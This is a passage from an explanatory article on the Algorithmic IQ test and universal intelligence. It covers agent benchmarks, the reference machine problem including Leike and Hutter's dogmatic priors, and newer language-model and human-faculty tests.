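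The same program can therefore gain or lose about 25 points depending on its settings. Vadinský found pronounced differences between settings and smaller ones between the agents' overall results. An AIQ score describes an agent with particular settings, so a fair comparison requires tuning each agent with similar effort. Picking the best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good an agent is, unless the tester reruns the winner on new programs.

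The number of actions affected scores more than Legg and Veness had reported. Vadinský tested five versions of each agent on tapes with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of symbols rose, and the ranking of the agents changed. MC-AIXI's scores fell most. Average scores on the 20-symbol tape differed significantly from those on each of the other tapes. Longer observations did not significantly affect average scores, as in the 2011 experiments, though MC-AIXI's rank changed.

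Vadinský used the same settings throughout, and he suggested that the agents might have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol tape. If so, retuning them for each tape might restore the original order. But an agent that needs new settings whenever the number of actions changes is less general than its score on one tape suggests.

### What the random programs contain

In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, Vadinský also examined the test's programs and found that about 17% of them return random rewards whatever the agent does. A simple example, `,%..`, reads the agent's action, replaces it with a random symbol, and writes that symbol as both reward and observation. It passes the test's filter, but every agent's expected score on it is zero.

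Such programs pull all the scores towards zero without favouring any agent. Suppose two agents average 50 and 60 on the other 83% of programs. Their AIQs would be 41.5 and 49.8, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.3. The random rewards also add noise, which makes a small gap harder to detect.

At least 74% of the programs contain some pointless code even after the test's own clean-up, and this code slows the test down. In `++,..`, for instance, the plus signs have no effect because the comma overwrites the cell.

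Vadinský changed the generator so that it removes more pointless code and produces far fewer programs with random rewards. He also added an option to set a minimum program length, which makes the test harder. Saving intermediate results cut the running time by 30%, and stopping the test once the scores had settled cut it further, by more than 40%.

The thesis also suggests that the default test may be too simple to show the real differences between agents. If so, replacing the random-reward programs would not be enough, because the remaining environments would still be too easy for the test to separate a good learner from a better one.

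### Agents with neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a neural network to learn from rewards, became prominent after 2011. Its best-known early success was deep Q-learning, which learned to play Atari games from screen images. A table like Q(0)'s could not hold an entry for every possible image, so the network estimates the values instead.

In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman compared ordinary Q-learning with two deep learning agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Both agents adjust a network to make it more likely to choose actions that led to high rewards. PPO also limits how far its behaviour can change in one update, which makes learning more stable.

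Given enough time, the three agents reached similar maximum scores, but their scores differed widely in short episodes. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. The slow start is unsurprising because VPG and PPO collect a batch of experience before each update. With a batch of 500 cycles, for example, they would update only twice in a 1,000-cycle episode, whereas Q-learning updates its table after every cycle. Vadinský and Zeman found that results depended on the batch size.

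Dvořák's 2024 master's thesis, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* (Evaluating deep Q-learning agents using an algorithmic IQ test), tested two versions of deep Q-learning. The first stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The second adds another network to make learning more stable. Dvořák used an evolutionary search to find good settings for both. They finished among the top agents, but neither scored significantly higher than ordinary Q-learning, and their scores did not differ significantly from each other. Vadinský and Dvořák (2025) followed the thesis with a conference paper, *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*.

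The small size of the task is one likely reason for these results. With five observations and five actions, a Q-learning table has only 25 entries, so an agent gains little from a network designed for millions of possible images. The lack of significant differences fits Vadinský's suspicion that the default test is too simple, though it does not prove that the agents are equally good. A test of general ability should ideally detect the things deep Q-learning can do that a table cannot.

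### What a sensible ranking proves

Legg and Veness wrote that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. An experiment can only show that the theoretical model behaves as expected when approximated, and that approximating it raises no insurmountable difficulties. They thought their results had shown this, but called for more work.

The experiments succeeded on those terms. Scores rose when agents had longer to learn and when MC-AIXI searched more, and a second researcher got the same ranking of agents with a new sample of programs. The ranking is much weaker as evidence that AIQ measures intelligence.

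Part of the ranking was almost guaranteed. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so the best version of Q(λ) should score at least as high as the best version of Q(0), unless noise or an incomplete search of the settings affects the results. Many other tests would also rank Random last and rank an agent that ignores observations below agents that use them. Legg and Veness had expected the ranking because they knew how the agents worked, and a test that only rewards learning in small environments could produce it too.

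AIXI comes first by design under the definition, so a good approximation of it ought to do well on the test. MC-AIXI's first place therefore cannot show independently that the definition is right. Legg and Veness had also helped to create the two highest-scoring agents, HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. The result is still some evidence of how well the approximation works, because MC-AIXI was not certain to win. It learns with context trees, which are very different from BF programs, and it lost its lead in short episodes.

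Better evidence would come from predicting performance on tasks outside the test. Zeman's 2023 master's thesis, *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test*, offers a little evidence of this kind. Its comparison of VPG and PPO gave much the same result as other benchmarks, which Zeman regarded as support for AIQ. But two closely related agents are too few to establish a correlation. A stronger study would score many different agents on AIQ, then check whether the scores predict how well they learn games or control robots.

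AIQ also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, because the original definition of intelligence is based only on the reward an agent collects. MC-AIXI needed far more computation than the other agents, and its score rose when it ran more simulations. In practice, an agent that scores two points less but uses a thousandth of the computation may be the better choice. Vadinský pointed to a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to adjust intelligence for the resources used, and he added a measure of agents' reaction times to the test. Reporting reaction times alongside AIQ can separate agents with similar scores.

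Nobody appears to have published an AIQ score for a language model. Some unrelated benchmarks use the same abbreviation, so an "AIQ" reported for a chatbot may not come from Legg and Veness's test. One obstacle is the number of model calls. Running 10,000 episodes of 100,000 cycles would require a billion decisions, each of which might need a separate call. A smaller test with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 cycles would need only a million, but its sampling error would be about three times as large.

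## The reference machine problem and other sources of test tasks

All the AIQ scores so far come from BF programs. In another language, different environments would have short programs, so different tasks would dominate the score. Changing the language changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but the weights are powers of two, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

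Legg and Veness compared the effects of several kinds of reference machine. Lisp is a programming language built around lists. On a Lisp-like machine, environments that involve lists would have short programs and large weights, so a developer could raise an agent's score fastest by making it good with lists. Prolog programs consist of logical rules, so a Prolog-like machine would give more weight to environments with a logical structure. A very simple machine favours small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests.

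A complicated reference machine could favour almost any kind of task. Legg and Veness thought the best complicated machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as common in the test as it is in life. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They started with a simple machine because realistic ones are much harder to develop.

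### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that, for any environment, a badly chosen reference machine can make that environment almost completely determine every agent's score. He repeated the result in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, in a journal issue dated December 2009.

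The proof starts with an ordinary machine and changes how it reads programs. With a setting of 10 zeros, the new machine works like this:

| Program | What the new machine does |
|---|---|
| `1` | runs the chosen environment |
| between 1 and 10 zeros, then a `1` | never stops |
| 11 zeros, then any program p | runs p as the ordinary machine would |

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program that is preceded by 11 zeros. The chosen environment now has a one-bit program and a weight of one half. Every other environment needs at least 11 extra bits, and the weights of all these environments add up to less than 0.0005.

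Suppose the chosen environment is chess. An agent that earned the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5. A general learner that earned half the reward at chess and performed perfectly elsewhere would score about 0.25. Legg and Hutter had ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learner, and this reference machine could reverse that order.

Hibbard also examined what happens without any preference for simple environments. He took all environments with a given number of states, allowed no state to occur twice, and gave every environment the same weight. All agents then get the same score. For each environment that gives a high reward at some point, there is another that is identical except for a low reward at that point, so agents cannot use past experience to predict what comes next. A useful test therefore needs weights that allow agents to learn from the past.

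Hibbard's remedy was to use an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. BF partly fits this advice. Müller did not design it to favour particular environments, but its only arithmetic is adding or subtracting 1.

### Leike and Hutter's result

Leike and Hutter proved a stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They showed that a bad reference machine can also ruin the behaviour of AIXI, the agent that scores highest on the scale.

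The choice of reference machine matters much less for a program that only predicts a sequence. Such a program sees the correct answer after every guess, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids. If its starting weights make an action look disastrous, it may never try that action, and so never discover the mistake.

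Leike and Hutter's argument exploits this difference:

1. AIXI starts with some weight on every computable environment. Someone can move most of the weight to a single environment, and the weights remain valid as long as no environment's weight falls to zero.
2. Choose any routine that a program can carry out, such as always pressing the same button. Then construct a trap, an environment that behaves as AIXI would normally expect while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.
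3. Give the trap 100 times as much weight as AIXI's normal mixture of environments.
4. While AIXI follows the routine, the trap and the normal mixture predict exactly the same observations. Nothing AIXI sees can change the odds of 100 to 1.
5. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI expects at most 1/101, or about 0.01, from departing. If it expects 0.3 from the routine, it will continue, even if another action would really earn 1 every time.

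Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a "dogmatic prior". In one of their examples, the task is to predict bits, and the routine gets every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the routine and earns a third of the available reward, although random guessing would earn half.

The result undermines universal intelligence as an objective scale. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. An ordinary AIXI can also score close to zero on a measure rigged to put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

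They also weakened the apparent support for the definition from Hutter's convergence proofs, because the relevant theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. Adding extra exploration to AIXI can overcome bad starting weights, but the agent would then have to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that could be used to restrict the choice. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to base a definition on how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Another option is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement also may not exclude dogmatic machines. In the example above, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes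 only about seven extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the routine is simple.

### How well AIQ answers the objection

Legg and Veness knew of Hibbard's objection and called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the definition. They accepted that bad machines exist, but believed that a test based on a fairly simple and natural machine would give sensible results. They also argued that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first train on samples from that machine. They expected the choice of machine to matter for weaker agents, though perhaps not enough to prevent a useful test.

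Their evidence was that agents ranked sensibly on BF. It was the first machine they tried, which gave them some hope that it was not special, but it was also the only one, and they acknowledged that it was a single data point. They tried variations, such as changing the order of outputs or the number of different tape symbols, but all of them kept the same language. Vadinský later found that even changing the number of symbols could change the ranking when the agents' settings stayed the same.

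Hibbard, Leike and Hutter proved that bad reference machines exist, but their examples are contrived, and they did not prove that such machines are common. AIQ's sign bit rules out one of the strangest cases, because an agent that does nothing scores zero in any language. But the general problem remains, since someone could still rig a machine to favour an agent that works out the sign from its first reward and then follows a memorised routine.

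A stronger test would score the same agents on several unrelated languages and check whether the ranking stays the same. Legg and Veness called for more reference machines and suggested adapting the one used in the C-test, which has three memory registers instead of a tape. That machine would need new instructions for reading the agent's actions and returning rewards.

### Should simple environments count more?

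Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the preference for simple environments would need a justification. Legg and Hutter relied on Occam's razor. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) considered this a mistake in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcomed the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but knew of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argued that simplicity and complexity exist side by side in nature and society, where particles combine into molecules and planets, and people into firms and nations.

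Dominitz and Manski also object that "simplicity" is vague. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone chooses a reference machine, but people who disagree about what is simple can choose different machines.

Their point about likelihood is harder to answer. Preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence does not require a test made up mostly of simple tasks. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2008. In the test, a program is a task given to the agent, not an explanation the agent proposes. Longer programs make harder tasks, so arguably they should count for more.

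Hibbard recognised that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. With infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually approach zero as complexity increases. But a tester could still give the most weight to moderately complex environments and reduce the weight only for more complex ones.

Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, but this approach still needs weights. The least controversial step in decision theory is to discard any option that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one possible environment. Leike and Hutter proved that this step eliminates no agent if the possible environments include all computable ones, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. A single ranking therefore requires someone to decide how much each environment counts.

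### Small generated environments

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. They designed an "anytime" test for people, animals and machines of any ability or speed. The test adjusts its tasks to the test-taker's level. A tester can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Because the tasks adapt, the tester also doesn't have to choose one mixture of simple and complex environments for everyone.

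Javier Insa-Cabrera, working with Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, tested a prototype on people and on Q-learning. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), he wanted to check whether the difference in their scores matched the real difference in intelligence. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had three, six or nine randomly connected states. The rewarding and punishing states changed over time along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated an environment's complexity by compressing its description with the file-compression program gzip.

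People did no better on the test than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also thought the test had moved too far from universal intelligence, because its environments did not come from a language that can express every computable environment.

Their explanation is plausible, but AIQ could have the same weakness. People usually rely on knowledge of objects, language and other people, which is of little use in a random BF program. Legg and Veness found many of the longer programs incomprehensible. A universal language can express realistic environments, but a sample of short programs may contain hardly any.

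### Language models as the reference machine

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds human knowledge into the reference machine of a new test, the C-test ONE. He replaces the original C-test's small artificial computer with a language model, and the programs are descriptions in ordinary language. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" generates a sequence that starts with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia.

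Difficulty is still a form of Levin's Kt complexity. The test measures how unexpected a description is to the reference model after it has seen the start of the sequence, instead of counting the description's letters. It then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to produce the continuation. A description with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ that takes 1,024 tokens to carry out would have a difficulty of 40 + 10 = 50 bits.

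Another model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules and checks that they produce consistent sequences. It then looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check. If each letter appears as many times as its position in the alphabet, the next term is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, it is d. Finally, the reference model has to continue the sequence correctly using a description. The models taking the test do not get the description and must give the next five terms without an error.

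This lets a small model set problems that much stronger models cannot solve, because following a rule is easier than discovering it. Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, as the reference machine and obtained 51 usable sequences from the 151 generated.

He tested twelve language models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did worse on sequences with higher calculated difficulty, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. For the ten models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the two measures of ability had a correlation of 0.76.

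Part of this success can be explained without complexity theory, since the length in characters of the rule as Gemini first wrote it had a correlation of −0.68 with performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate is below one third for sequences above 190 bits, but the evidence is limited because only 10 of the 51 sequences are that difficult.

Hernández-Orallo also did what Legg and Veness had recommended and tried more than one reference machine. The rankings of the twelve models barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Other results changed more:

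| Reference model | Usable sequences | Correlation between difficulty and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 |

Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were also about 1.46 times as high as those measured with Qwen3-14B, so a score in bits has a fixed meaning only if the tester names the reference model. The stable ranking is encouraging, but all three machines are language models trained on human text, and two are from the same family. A very different machine might produce a different ranking.

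Several other choices remain arbitrary. The sequences are in English and draw mainly on Western culture. Gemini searches for short descriptions but cannot prove that it has found the shortest, and it was also one of the twelve models tested. When Hernández-Orallo gave two of the reference models the same 28 sequences, each model's own difficulty ratings predicted its results better than the other model's ratings did, although the effect was small for Phi-4-reasoning. Legg and Hutter complained that the original test was passive, and the new one still is. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step.

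### Human faculties as the source of tasks

Legg has since worked on a test that uses people as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg as the last author, proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence based on ten faculties from research on human cognition. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

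The framework calls for varied tasks that target each faculty. Testers would keep the tasks private so developers could not train a system on the answers, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Each system would get a profile showing what percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty. A score below the human median in even one faculty would count as a significant weakness.

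Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems rather than test results. They found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics on new tasks.

Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey marked tests down for being centred on humans, so the new framework would probably get a "no" for universality. The framework also reports ten results, where universal intelligence gives one number, so testers don't have to decide how much each faculty counts. They still have to choose the tasks within each faculty and decide how to combine the scores on those tasks.

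The aims differ, however. Legg and Hutter wrote *Universal Intelligence* to define intelligence for any machine, including those very unlike humans. Burnell and colleagues wanted to know how close AI systems are to matching human abilities, which requires comparing them with people. They acknowledge that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. The main text does not discuss universal intelligence, so the paper is not evidence that Legg has abandoned the earlier definition.

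The human baseline makes the results easier to interpret than an AIQ score, but two systems that outperform everyone in the sample on a faculty get the same percentile, even if one is far more capable.
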